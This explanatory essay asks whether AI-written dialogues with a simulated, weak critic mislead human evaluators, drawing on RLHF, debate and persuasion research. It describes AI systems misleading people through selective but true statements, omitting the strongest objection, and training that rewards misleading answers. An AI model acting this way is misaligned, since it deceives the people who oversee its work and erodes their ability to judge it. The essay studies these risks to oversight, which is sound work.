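# Do AI-generated dialogues with simulated critics mislead human evaluators?

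## What a dialogue with a simulated critic is and how it could mislead

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an answer as a conversation in which one speaker defends a conclusion and another doubts it. Authors have used this form since Plato, and Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632 gave the losing side to a character named Simplicio. When one AI system writes both parts, the doubting speaker is a *simulated critic*. An *evaluator* is a person who reads the dialogue and decides whether to accept the answer. Evaluators may become more confident in the answer than they should be, because they see the critic lose an argument whose outcome the AI system chose.

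In a hypothetical case, a company is moving its customer records to a new database, and an engineer asks an AI system to check the script that copies them. The system replies with a dialogue. The first speaker says that the script loses no data. A skeptic objects that a column name in the old database may be misspelled, "adress" for "address", in which case the script would find no matching column and fail to copy the addresses. The first speaker answers that the script compares every column name with the new database before it copies anything, and halts at the first mismatch. The skeptic agrees that this settles the matter. Neither speaker mentions that the script drops every row whose key, the field that identifies a customer, is empty, and that the old database has several hundred such rows.

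Everything the two speakers said about column names is true, but the conclusion is false. The skeptic is a *weak critic*, one that leaves out the strongest available objection. The engineer can't tell from the dialogue whether the system detected the empty keys and avoided mentioning them, or simply missed them.

Ordinary AI products already give answers in two voices. Google's help page *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM* describes a default format in which two AI hosts discuss documents that the user has uploaded to NotebookLM, the company's research assistant. TechRadar's *Google NotebookLM's AI podcast hosts can now get into an argument* reports that users can also choose a "Critique" or a "Debate".

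### Four formats

The engineer could have received the same verdict on the script in any of four formats.

1. An explanation with no critic. The system states that the script loses no data and gives its reasons. Any doubts have to come from the engineer.
2. A simulated critic who is answered, as in the dialogue above.
3. Objections left unanswered. The system sets reasons for doubt beside its reasons for confidence and rebuts none of them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested a close relative, an explanation with arguments for and against the AI's answer.
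4. An *independent critic*, meaning a person or model that chooses its own objections and gains nothing if the engineer accepts the claim. A colleague who reads the script would qualify.

A written dialogue with a simulated critic can look exactly like one with an independent critic, but the system picks the simulated critic's objection. If a colleague had searched the script for faults and reported nothing worse than misspelled columns, the engineer would have learned something about the script, though how much would depend on the colleague's chance of spotting a real fault. The simulated dialogue mainly shows the engineer that the system could write a question it was able to answer.

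But independence does not guarantee a strong objection. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examined small committees of AI models that discussed a question and chose among fixed options. When the experimenters forced one member to disagree, the member on the receiving end reported leaning toward disagreement in 76.0% of cases but changed its option in only 7.7%, compared with 6.4% without the intervention. No humans took part. The paper recommends giving the members different information or tools, since a second model with the same prompt and knowledge adds little. For the migration script, that might mean letting the critic query the old database, where the empty keys are visible.

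The engineer might not notice the gap without help. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people spot different flaws in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers read one chain of reasoning about a moral scenario and reported whether it contained an error. The researchers had left some chains clean and altered others by removing a step or adding a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants flagged 69% of the contradictions but only 39% of the omissions, and some of that 39% was probably guesswork, since they also flagged about 16% of the clean chains. Agreement with the AI's verdict was only slightly lower when a step was missing, averaging 4.00 on a seven-point scale against 4.21 for clean reasoning. A confident tone made people less likely to flag errors but hardly changed their agreement or trust. The study used moral judgments, which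 are very different from database code, and it didn't include a skeptic. But the dropped rows are also an omission, and the engineer has one more reason not to check the script if a skeptic seems to have inspected it already.

### What counts as misleading

A dialogue misleads an evaluator if it raises their false acceptance rate, or if it raises their certainty without making their judgments more accurate. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts as correct. *Certainty* is how sure the evaluator is of a judgment, whether they accept or reject the answer.

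A rise in acceptance alone proves nothing, because a good explanation ought to win acceptance for right answers. Suppose an evaluator judges twenty answers, ten right and ten wrong. Given plain explanations, the evaluator accepts six of the right ones and two of the wrong ones, eight in all. Given dialogues, the evaluator accepts twelve. Those twelve could be made up in several ways:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct judgments out of 20 |
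|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 6 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Dialogues, outcome A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Dialogues, outcome B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Dialogues, outcome C | 8 | 4 | 12 | 14 |

In outcome A the dialogues helped. In outcome B all four extra acceptances were mistakes, and the rate of false acceptance rose from 20% to 60%. In outcome C the evaluator made as many correct judgments as before, but false acceptance doubled because the dialogues made the evaluator more willing to accept anything. How bad that is depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a sound migration script wastes an afternoon, while accepting the faulty one loses customer records. If researchers report only that acceptances rose from eight to twelve, readers cannot tell which outcome occurred.

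An evaluator can become overconfident without changing any judgment. Suppose the evaluator still gets fourteen of twenty judgments right, but their average certainty rises from 70% to 90%. Their accuracy is 70%, so they were well calibrated before and are overconfident now. An engineer who is 70% sure will probably try the script on a copy of the database first, but one who is 90% sure may not. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of persuasion by chatbots, measured opinion and confidence separately and found that conversation made people more certain of their positions whether or not their opinions had changed.

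Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example of adequate measurement in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recorded how often a model's answers were correct, how often people approved them, how often people judged wrongly, and how often people approved an answer when it was wrong (the rate of false acceptance). They also asked participants how certain they were, on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, but cautioned that these numbers are not true probabilities because the bonus scheme had discouraged participants from choosing 50%.

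### Why human judgments matter

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot until the second model predicts high ratings for its answers. As Wen and colleagues point out, the second model reproduces the raters' weaknesses. If raters approve an answer more readily after a skeptic has conceded, training will favor answers in which skeptics concede, even if nobody intends this. An objection that is easy to answer sets up the concession as well as a hard one does, and is easier to write.

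Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that such training makes models more misleading. Wen and colleagues reported that it raised false acceptance by 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and by 18 on programming problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of these increases. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They do accept that, in general, optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports this point. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase, and in a marketplace test the model also produced more of every kind of misleading language that the study tracked. One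 kind was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as in the migration dialogue.

Human judgment is also a last check before an AI system's work takes effect, as when the engineer decides whether to run the script. In research on this kind of oversight, the evaluator is also called the *judge*. A *debater* argues for an assigned answer and tries to win, while a *critic* looks for faults, and a model used as a critic is a *critique model*. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the judge. In *consultancy*, the usual comparison, a single system argues for one answer. Experiments on both score the judge against a known truth. A dialogue with a simulated critic is closer to consultancy, even though it reads like a debate. One system writes both voices and argues for one answer, and neither voice has the job of finding the empty keys.

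### The direct evidence

No published experiment appears to have varied the strength of the critic in an AI-written dialogue and then counted how many wrong answers people accepted. The closest is a study of persuasion about diet.

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan hold text conversations with an AI agent that urged them to eat better. For three quarters of the participants, a second agent, "Yuu", joined as a fellow target of the persuasion and began by voicing doubts. In two conditions, Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns, and one of these began with a friendly chat between Yuu and the participant. In another condition, they had the chat but Yuu was never persuaded. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote both agents' lines, so Yuu was effectively a simulated critic, though it wasn't called one.

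In the first two turns, while the skeptic Yuu was still doubtful, participants were less accepting than those without a Yuu. Their acceptance jumped at the turn where Yuu gave in. After a friendly chat, a persuaded Yuu produced 0.63 points more attitude change on a five-point scale than an unpersuaded Yuu did. That gap is not strong evidence that a conceding skeptic sways people, because people who talked to the persuader alone also changed 0.36 points more than those who sat beside an unpersuaded Yuu. By subtraction, a persuaded Yuu produced about 0.27 points more change than no Yuu after a chat and about 0.16 points less without one, and neither difference was statistically significant. The simplest reading is that Yuu's doubts made participants somewhat less receptive to the persuader and Yuu's concession reversed that effect.

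Participants also had no wrong answer to accept, because they were reporting how they wanted to eat. They all took part in the conversation, whereas the engineer only reads one. Sasaki and Inaba list varying the strength of the counter-arguments as future work.

An older experiment, *Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018), did make people spectators. It showed 209 people short clips of animated characters recommending a film. Ratings of the film rose by an average of 0.60 points when one character persuaded another, 0.41 when two characters addressed the viewer, and 0.29 when a single character did. The differences between the three settings were not significant. The character being persuaded only listened and raised no objections.

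Research on AI-generated podcasts, which put two scripted voices before a large audience, has mostly had aims other than testing whether the second voice matters. According to *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), most articles on NotebookLM recommend the podcasts for teaching or patient education. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 Americans both a page of search results and a NotebookLM podcast on a contested topic such as gun control or abortion, and varied which came first. They report more attitude change among people who began with the podcast, but the order explained only about 0.3% of the remaining variation. The coefficient behind that result also describes attitudes before participants had seen or heard anything, so the result is hard to attribute to the podcast. The study had no single-speaker version for comparison. Participants reported how certain they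 were, but the paper does not analyze those replies. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played one AI-made podcast to 60 people and told only some of them where it came from. Surprisingly, those who knew that an AI had made it reported less need to check its facts, but this result doesn't show whether a second voice matters.

Live conversation with a chatbot is better studied. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, while *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* found little difference between the two. A person in a live conversation can raise any objection they think of and so acts as an independent critic, whereas someone reading a finished dialogue sees only the objections that the system chose. The closest natural comparison would be to have people judge answers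 by reading other people's conversations with an AI, but no study seems to have done this.

The missing experiment would present the same right and wrong answers as plain explanations, as dialogues with a strong objection and as dialogues with a weak one, and would record whether participants accept each answer and how certain they are. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* names two conditions for such a test. Participants must be unable to work out the answer themselves, or they won't need the explanation, and the AI must be wrong fairly often, or even a person who trusts everything will do well. Dialogues add a further difficulty, because when the answer is wrong, the strongest objection has no honest rebuttal. If the skeptic in the migration dialogue asks about empty keys, the first speaker must either concede or make something up, so strengthening the objection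 also changes the reply.

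## What a failed objection should tell a reader

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a reader learns when a critic finds no serious fault in a claim.

### A worked example

Suppose half the claims a reader meets are sound and half are flawed, and an able, independent critic examines all of them. The critic raises a strong objection, one that ought to make the reader hesitate, to 70% of the flawed claims and, by mistake, to 10% of the sound ones. The reader now meets a claim to which the critic has raised no strong objection.

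Out of 1,000 claims, 500 are sound, and 90% of those (450) escape a strong objection. The other 500 are flawed, and 30% of those (150) escape too. So 600 claims escape in all, and 450 of the 600 are sound, which is 75%. As a formula:

P(sound | no strong objection) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

The numerator is the probability that a claim is sound and escapes, and the denominator is the probability that a claim escapes, sound or not. The critic's silence raises the probability that the claim is sound from 50% to 75%.

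A less able critic might catch only 20% of the flawed claims while making as many mistakes about the sound ones as the previous critic. The same 450 sound claims would escape, but so would 400 flawed ones, so the probability that an escaped claim is sound would be 450/850, or about 53%.

Now suppose the critic is able again, but the person who made the claims deletes 80% of the strong objections from the transcripts. Of the 350 strong objections to flawed claims, 70 survive, and of the 50 to sound claims, 10 survive. The reader sees no strong objection to 490 sound claims and 430 flawed ones, so the probability that such a claim is sound is again about 53%. If every strong objection is deleted, all 1,000 claims look alike and the probability stays at 50%.

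| Critic | Sound claims that escape | Flawed claims that escape | Probability that an escaping claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and independent | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 75% |
| Catches only 20% of flawed claims | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 53% |
| Able, but the author deletes 80% of strong objections | 490 of 500 | 430 of 500 | 53% |
| Able, but the author deletes all strong objections | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% |

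A reader who mistakes a fully censored critic for an able independent one will be 75% confident in claims that warrant only 50% confidence. If the reader accepts every claim the critic fails to refute, they will accept 30% of false claims with the able critic and 100% with the censored one.

Selection and inability both weaken the evidence by letting flawed claims pass almost as often as sound ones. The value of the critic's silence depends only on how often sound claims pass relative to flawed ones. That ratio is 90 to 30, or 3 to 1, with the able critic, and about 1.1 to 1 with either the less able critic or the author who deletes 80%. A reader can't tell from the transcript which problem is present, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to repair the format. A more capable critic would fix inability but wouldn't stop an author from deleting what the critic finds.

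A reader who is unsure which kind of critic wrote the objections can still use Bayes' rule. If the able critic and the fully censored one seem equally likely, the probability that the claim is true is about 59%, which is below the midpoint between 50% and 75%. Every claim survives the censored critic and only 60% survive the able one, so a transcript with no successful objection is some evidence of censorship.

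The objection that does appear also gives the reader some evidence. In the migration example, suppose that one flawed script in twenty fails only because of a misspelled column name. If the first speaker's reply is true, it rules those scripts out, leaving 500 sound scripts and 475 flawed ones. The chance that the script is sound then rises from 50% to about 51%. If the author chose the objection because it had an easy answer, the exchange about "adress" should not raise the engineer's confidence any further.

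### Weak evidence that backfires

Real readers may gain much more than that, because people draw conclusions from the weakness of an argument as well as from its content. In 2011 the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman described what they called the *weak evidence effect*. According to a summary of their experiments by Brown University (2011), people given weak evidence for a prediction can find it less likely than people given no evidence.

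The post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces the wording of one experiment about hybrid and electric cars. Participants read that wide use of such cars could reduce carbon emissions, and estimated how likely it was that they would make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. Some also read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit. Those participants gave lower estimates, although other people who saw only the sentence about the tax credit rated it as evidence in favor. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes another experiment, in which 98 people read about the 2010 midterm elections a month before the vote. Some also learned that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado.

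Fernbach considered the effect a mistake. He told Good Morning America that people focus too much on the weak item in front of them and think less about other facts. He was describing quick, intuitive judgments, which all five experiments required.

A more charitable explanation is that whoever mentioned the $250 credit would presumably have mentioned a larger one if it existed. A commenter under *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* made this point, arguing that people should consider why a source reported a given fact. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) supports the point with a mathematical model of selective publication, in which weak evidence for a hypothesis can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief in it.

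Faint praise is an everyday example of how weak support can make a reader less convinced. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 students at Cardiff University a fictional application from James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and rated him again. When his mathematics teacher wrote only that James was punctual and tried to look smart, ratings fell. The same words from a tutor who met James once a term had no reliable effect. When the teacher had first praised James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised his rating.

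Harris and colleagues explained the fall by considering three things the teacher could report: that James is good at mathematics, that he is not, or nothing about it. Silence lowers belief when it is less likely for a good mathematician than for a bad one, that is, when P(n|h) < P(n|¬h), where *n* is silence and *h* the hypothesis that James is good. The calculation has the same form as the worked example, with missing praise in place of the missing objection. The condition holds for a teacher who knows James's ability and wants to help him, but hardly for a tutor who knows nothing about it. They compare the teacher to a railway timetable. If Oxford is missing from a complete timetable, the train does not stop there, but its absence from a partial one means little. In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), they again attribute the effect to an inference from missing evidence.

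The study had few students, and the difference between teacher and tutor was significant only on a one-tailed test, but a larger experiment supports the same idea. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) invented a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who must decide whether their average length is above 5 inches. Two contestants can see all five, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides "longer", the other if the judge decides "shorter", and the judge knows this.

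The 723 participants first predicted which stick from an example set each contestant would show. Then they played the judge, saw one stick, and gave their belief on a scale where 50 was neutral. Weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", backfired among the 485 participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Their average answer was 34.7. The average among the other 238 was 50.1, so the weak stick had essentially no effect on them.

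Arithmetic shows why the first group's argument had merit. Assume that lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 9 inches. If the contestant picked the 6-inch stick at random, the other four should average 5 inches and the whole set 5.2. If the 6-inch stick is the longest of the five, the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches, so they should average 3.5 inches and the whole set 4.0.

Barnett and colleagues did not control what participants expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Participants also always predicted the contestants' choices before judging, which may have prompted them to think about motives. One rival explanation did nearly as well in the statistical comparison. According to it, people count an argument against its own side if it falls below a minimum acceptable strength, without considering who chose it or why.

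### How a feeble objection could help a claim

An objection is evidence against a claim, so under the weak evidence effect, a weak objection can make a reader more confident in the claim. If a critic knows the subject, wants to defeat the claim, and can find nothing worse than a misspelled column, the script is probably sound. A reader who reasons this way treats the critic as Harris and colleagues' students treated the mathematics teacher. Similarly, in four experiments where people heard both sides of a dispute, a weak case for one side often made them more confident in the other, especially if the other side's case was strong and came first. A dialogue follows the same order when it opens with a good argument for its conclusion and then brings in a skeptic with a weak objection.

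This inference can be correct when the critic is independent, but it goes wrong when the critic is simulated, because the skeptic's apparent wish to win had no part in choosing the objection. An altered version of the Stick Contest shows the size of the error. Suppose the contestant arguing for "shorter" shows a 4-inch stick. A judge who thinks it is the shortest of the five will infer that the others are between 4 and 9 inches long and that the whole set averages 6.0. Now suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" secretly chose that stick, as the least damaging one below 5 inches. The other four could then be any length except between 4 and 5 inches, and the set should average only about 4.9. The judge saw a real stick of the stated length and reached the wrong verdict solely because of a mistake about who picked it.

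If the rival explanation is correct, readers automatically count a weak objection in favor of its target, so knowing who picked the objection might not help. None of these experiments tested whether it does, and none included a speaker who answered the weak argument. Persuasion experiments on two-sided messages come closer, and some measured certainty directly.

### Why a suspicious reader might be safe

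Readers who know that the author chose the objections can protect themselves by treating a missing objection as a bad sign. In the worked example, a reader who knows that the author deletes every strong objection stays at 50% and makes no error. The economic theory of disclosure suggests that suspicious readers can even force an author to reveal everything.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the idea with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabeled box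 is empty. Because buyers will assume the worst, the seller does best to print the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal but not misreport them. Because he can always reveal everything, he conceals a fact only if doing so leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits cannot overestimate quality on average. Since concealment never lowers the estimate and cannot raise it on average, it never raises the estimate at all, and the salesman does just as well by telling the buyer everything relevant.

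The theory's prediction for the migration script is hopeful. An AI system with a sound script would have its skeptic ask about empty keys and would show how the script handles them, because readers would take anything weaker as a sign of a fault. A system with a faulty script could not do the same, and if its skeptic asked only about spelling, readers would infer that the script was faulty.

That prediction rests on assumptions that hold better for apples than for AI-written dialogues. Grossman assumes that sellers' statements are truthful and that buyers can check them after the sale at no cost. A language model can invent a rebuttal, and checking it may take the engineer as long as reviewing the script without help. When a dialogue is true but incomplete, as in the migration example, the truthfulness assumption holds, and the prediction depends on the other assumptions.

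Buyers must also know that the seller is informed. The engineer doesn't know whether the AI system is. A system with a sound script might overlook the strongest objection and so leave it unanswered. Its dialogue would look just like one from a system that was hiding something, so the engineer can't safely assume that the script is flawed.

A reader may also not notice that something is missing. Milgrom admits that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A buyer can see that a box of apples has no label, but a finished dialogue doesn't show that the question about empty keys was left out. Milgrom also analyzed a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This case is closer to a short dialogue, and the buyer's assumption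 still protects him from being fooled, but only if he knows that the salesman had more facts to choose from.

Finally, the buyer has to know what the seller wants, and the seller has to expect suspicion. Everyone knows that a salesman wants to sell, but a simulated critic appears to want the opposite, and a reader absorbed in the argument may respond to the character and forget the author. As for suspicion, RLHF trains a system to include the strongest objection only if raters mark down dialogues that lack it.

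### How much do people discount?

The theory also depends on readers drawing the right conclusions, which experimenters have tested. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), Farina, Fréchette and colleagues had 414 students play a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow one. A sender saw the urn's color and some balls drawn from it, then showed one or more of those balls to a receiver, who guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones.

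When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, receivers guessed 0.82 on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a ball drawn at random (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)). When the sender had drawn 50 balls and could show only one, an A meant very little, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time. If every sender showed the best ball available, the right guess would be about 0.50. A minority of senders were reluctant to mislead and held back their A's when the urn was yellow, which made an A slightly more informative. Receivers guessed 0.64, while the best guess was roughly 0.55 according to the paper's regression.

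So the receivers understood that the sender had selected the evidence, but made about two-thirds of the correction needed. If readers of a fully censored dialogue corrected by the same proportion, they would end up about 58% sure of a claim when they should be 50% sure. Readers of AI-written dialogues may well correct less. The receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn and what the sender wanted. They also played 30 rounds, learning the truth after each, and the figures come from the last 15. The engineer has one dialogue, no count of the objections the system considered, and no feedback until customers complain.

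People also seem to have trouble interpreting a message that covers one topic and skips another. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, some senders could disclose up to two attributes. They expected receivers to become more suspicious of the second attribute if they revealed only the first, so they disclosed more unfavorable information than senders with a single attribute. The receivers did not become more suspicious. An engineer who reasoned like these receivers would read a frank discussion of column names without wondering why it skipped keys.

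Forcing authors to include objections would not solve this. When senders in the urn game had exactly as many balls as they were allowed to show, they showed only about two-thirds of them. When they had 10 or 50, they showed nearly as many as they were allowed to, but chose flattering ones. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring people to disclose a fixed number of items does little when they have many to choose from. A rule that every AI answer must contain three objections would have the same weakness, since almost any claim has three objections that are easy to answer. Someone other than the author has to choose the objections, as in debate between AI systems, where the opponent gains by finding the strongest ones.

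## Persuasion experiments on messages that answer objections

Psychologists have spent decades testing how mentioning opposing arguments affects the persuasiveness of messages such as advertisements, political appeals and health campaigns. A *one-sided message* gives only arguments for its conclusion. A *two-sided message* also mentions arguments against it, and is *refutational* if it answers them and *nonrefutational* if it doesn't. The migration dialogue is a refutational two-sided message split between two speakers. In an ordinary leaflet with one voice, the author also chooses the objections and writes the replies, as an AI system does in a dialogue with a simulated critic. The only difference is that the leaflet has no character who appears to want the claim to fail.

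### Changing opinions

In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, on two-sided messages, which mention opposing arguments. He reports the results in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, refutational messages, which rebut the opposing arguments they mention, were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of r = .08. Across 65 studies, nonrefutational messages, which mention opposing arguments without rebutting them, were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with r = −.05. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (Allen, 1991) had already found that refutational messages were the most persuasive of the three and nonrefutational messages the least.

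The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. Here it measures how strongly persuasion is associated with the kind of message people read, and 0 means that it made no difference which message they read. Suppose that 1,000 people read each version and that half of all 2,000 are persuaded. Then r is the difference between the shares persuaded by the two messages. An r of .08 means that the refutational message persuaded 540 readers and the one-sided message 460. An r of −.05 means that the nonrefutational message persuaded 475 and the one-sided message 525.

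Allen considered two theories about these messages. He used the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of when people think carefully about a message, to predict that the effect would depend on whether the audience already agreed. The discounting hypothesis is that audiences trust a message less if it seems to hide the other side. The results were consistent with the discounting hypothesis but not with his prediction from the elaboration likelihood model.

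An audience that discounts one-sided messages resembles the suspicious buyers in Grossman's market for apples, who assume the worst about every apple the seller doesn't mention. But the audience may be much easier to satisfy. A reader who only wants to see that the author has thought about the other side could be reassured by any objection with a good answer, even a trivial one about a misspelled column name. O'Keefe sorted messages by whether they attacked the opposing arguments, not by how strong those arguments were.

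Answering objections also seems to make a message more believable. In an experiment reported in *The impact of refutation on credibility*, 853 teenagers saw messages against binge drinking or marijuana. They found messages that refuted objections more credible than messages that left them unanswered, though the difference depended on the issue and on whether the tone was emotional or rational.

Messages that refute objections may be more persuasive mostly because the reply adds another argument for the conclusion. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) compared 30 choices in the design of persuasive messages, and giving more evidence had the second-largest average effect (r = .225). An experiment on AI-written dialogues would therefore need, for comparison, a plain explanation that contains everything in the first speaker's reply.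 For the migration script, the explanation would state that the script compares every column name before copying anything, without a skeptic asking about it.

O'Keefe found that people tend to be more persuasive when they defend their claims against objections, as scholars of argument think they should. But he takes his rules for good argument mainly from a school called pragma-dialectics, which treats argument as a discussion between two parties and requires a person to defend a claim when the other party asks. An author who invents the other party can become more persuasive by answering its questions while leaving out any unwelcome ones.

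### Why a single message can go either way

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalyzed all 107 studies together and found an average effect of almost zero (r = −.002). The effects of the two kinds of two-sided message nearly cancel out. Weighting each of O'Keefe's averages by its number of studies gives (42 × .08 − 65 × .05) / 107, or about .001.

They also calculated two ranges that are easy to confuse. The 95% *confidence interval*, from −.035 to .030, shows where the average effect probably lies. The 95% *prediction interval*, from −.277 to .273, shows where the effect would probably lie in the next similar study. Roughly:

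prediction interval = average ± 2 × √(SE² + τ²)

Here SE is the uncertainty about the average, and τ is the spread of true effects across studies. The published intervals imply an SE of about .017 and a τ of about .14. Running more experiments would shrink SE but not τ, which comes from real differences between the studies.

With 1,000 readers for each message, as before, the figures look like this:

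| Two-sided compared with one-sided | r | Persuaded by the two-sided message | Persuaded by the one-sided message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, refutational | .08 | 540 | 460 |
| Average, nonrefutational | −.05 | 475 | 525 |
| Average, both kinds | −.002 | 499 | 501 |
| Low end of prediction interval | −.277 | about 360 | about 640 |
| High end of prediction interval | .273 | about 640 | about 360 |

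The prediction interval covers both kinds of two-sided message, but the difference between the two kinds explains only about a fifth of the variance in effects (τ²). If the remaining variance is the same for both kinds, the effect of a new refutational message would usually fall between about −.16 and .32, and about one refutational message in four would do worse than its one-sided counterpart.

O'Keefe and Hoeken checked whether the results became more dependable when they looked only at studies with something in common, such as the type of audience or content, and found that they mostly did not. For the 15 message choices with enough studies, they calculated 93 average effects for these narrower groups, and 90 had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative effects.

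A developer who tries one dialogue on one topic will learn little about the format, whatever the result. A fair test would use many answers on many topics.

The spread in effects may also matter more than the average when the author is an AI system trained on human ratings. The system produces many answers, and training favors the ones people approve of. If part of the spread comes from how authors word their messages, training could steer the system toward dialogues at the top of the range, where the effect is several times the average. Training would have less room to do this if the spread comes from differences between audiences.

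### Becoming more certain

A message can also make people surer of an opinion without changing it. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, treats certainty as a judgment about another judgment. For example, a shopper decides that she likes a bicycle, and then has some sense of whether she is right to like it.

In *What's in a frame anyway?*, Rucker, Petty and Briñol (2008) tested whether people become more certain when a message merely appears to have considered both sides. According to *What's in a Message Frame?* (Kellogg Insight, 2009), an article from the business school where Rucker taught, he got the idea from online shopping, when he noticed that Epinions sorted each customer's comments into pros and cons while Amazon printed them unsorted.

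The researchers ran five experiments with products such as a cordless telephone, a bicycle, toothpaste, a portable DVD player and a pain reliever. They kept the facts about the product the same and changed the frame. A two-sided frame let participants see that the source had considered both good and bad points, while a one-sided frame did not. Participants then reported how much they liked the product and how certain they were that their attitude was correct.

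The two-sided frame did not change how much people liked the product, but it made them more certain. They worried less that the source had left out something negative, and so felt they knew more. In one experiment they were also more willing to buy the product. Kellogg Insight gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, a newsletter article about the same experiments, adds that both groups remembered about the same number of details. The frame had less influence on people who already knew a lot about the subject.

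The participants' reasoning makes sense if the source looked for faults. A reviewer who searches hard and finds only trivial problems gives shoppers reason to think there are no serious ones, as the able critic's silence did in the worked example. But participants had to trust that someone had searched, and their certainty would presumably have risen as much if nobody had. According to Kellogg Insight, people conclude that there are no serious problems when the negative points are few and unimportant, and even when there are none. An AI system can create the same impression by having its simulated skeptic raise only trivial objections, such as a question about "adress".

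A serious objection could have the opposite effect. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2008) in which people were more certain of their attitude to a department store after reading only good or only bad information about it than after reading a mix of both. In another experiment, Koehler (1994) asked people to come up with hypotheses about, for example, a stranger's occupation. Those who argued for several possibilities were less confident than those who argued for one.

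An objection may therefore raise or lower a reader's certainty. Its presence suggests that the author has considered the other side, but its content may give the reader a reason to doubt the conclusion. A weak objection still suggests that the author has considered the other side and gives little reason for doubt, so a weak critic might raise certainty more than a strong one, though no experiment described here compared the two directly. If so, authors also have a reason to add weak objections instead of more weak support, since Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, found that weak arguments for a proposal can dilute a strong one.

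People are more likely to act on attitudes they are certain of, and they keep those attitudes for longer. Fazio and Zanna (1978) asked undergraduates how they felt about taking part in psychology experiments. When students were certain of their answers, those answers better predicted whether they would take part. People who are certain also tend to think less carefully about new information.

### Trying to object and failing

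People can also become more certain by looking for faults themselves. In 2004 Rucker and Petty studied people who had found an advertisement persuasive. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* reports that those who had tried to think of negative points were more certain of their new attitude than those who had considered only positive points. They had tried to *counterargue*, or think of objections to the message, and their failure made the product's case look stronger.

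The participants in that experiment acted as their own independent critics, so they knew that nobody had deleted their objections. How much their failure to find flaws should have reassured them depends on how good they were at finding them, as with the critics in the worked example. Someone who misses most flaws should become barely more confident after finding none, while an engineer who knows databases well could reasonably become much more confident.

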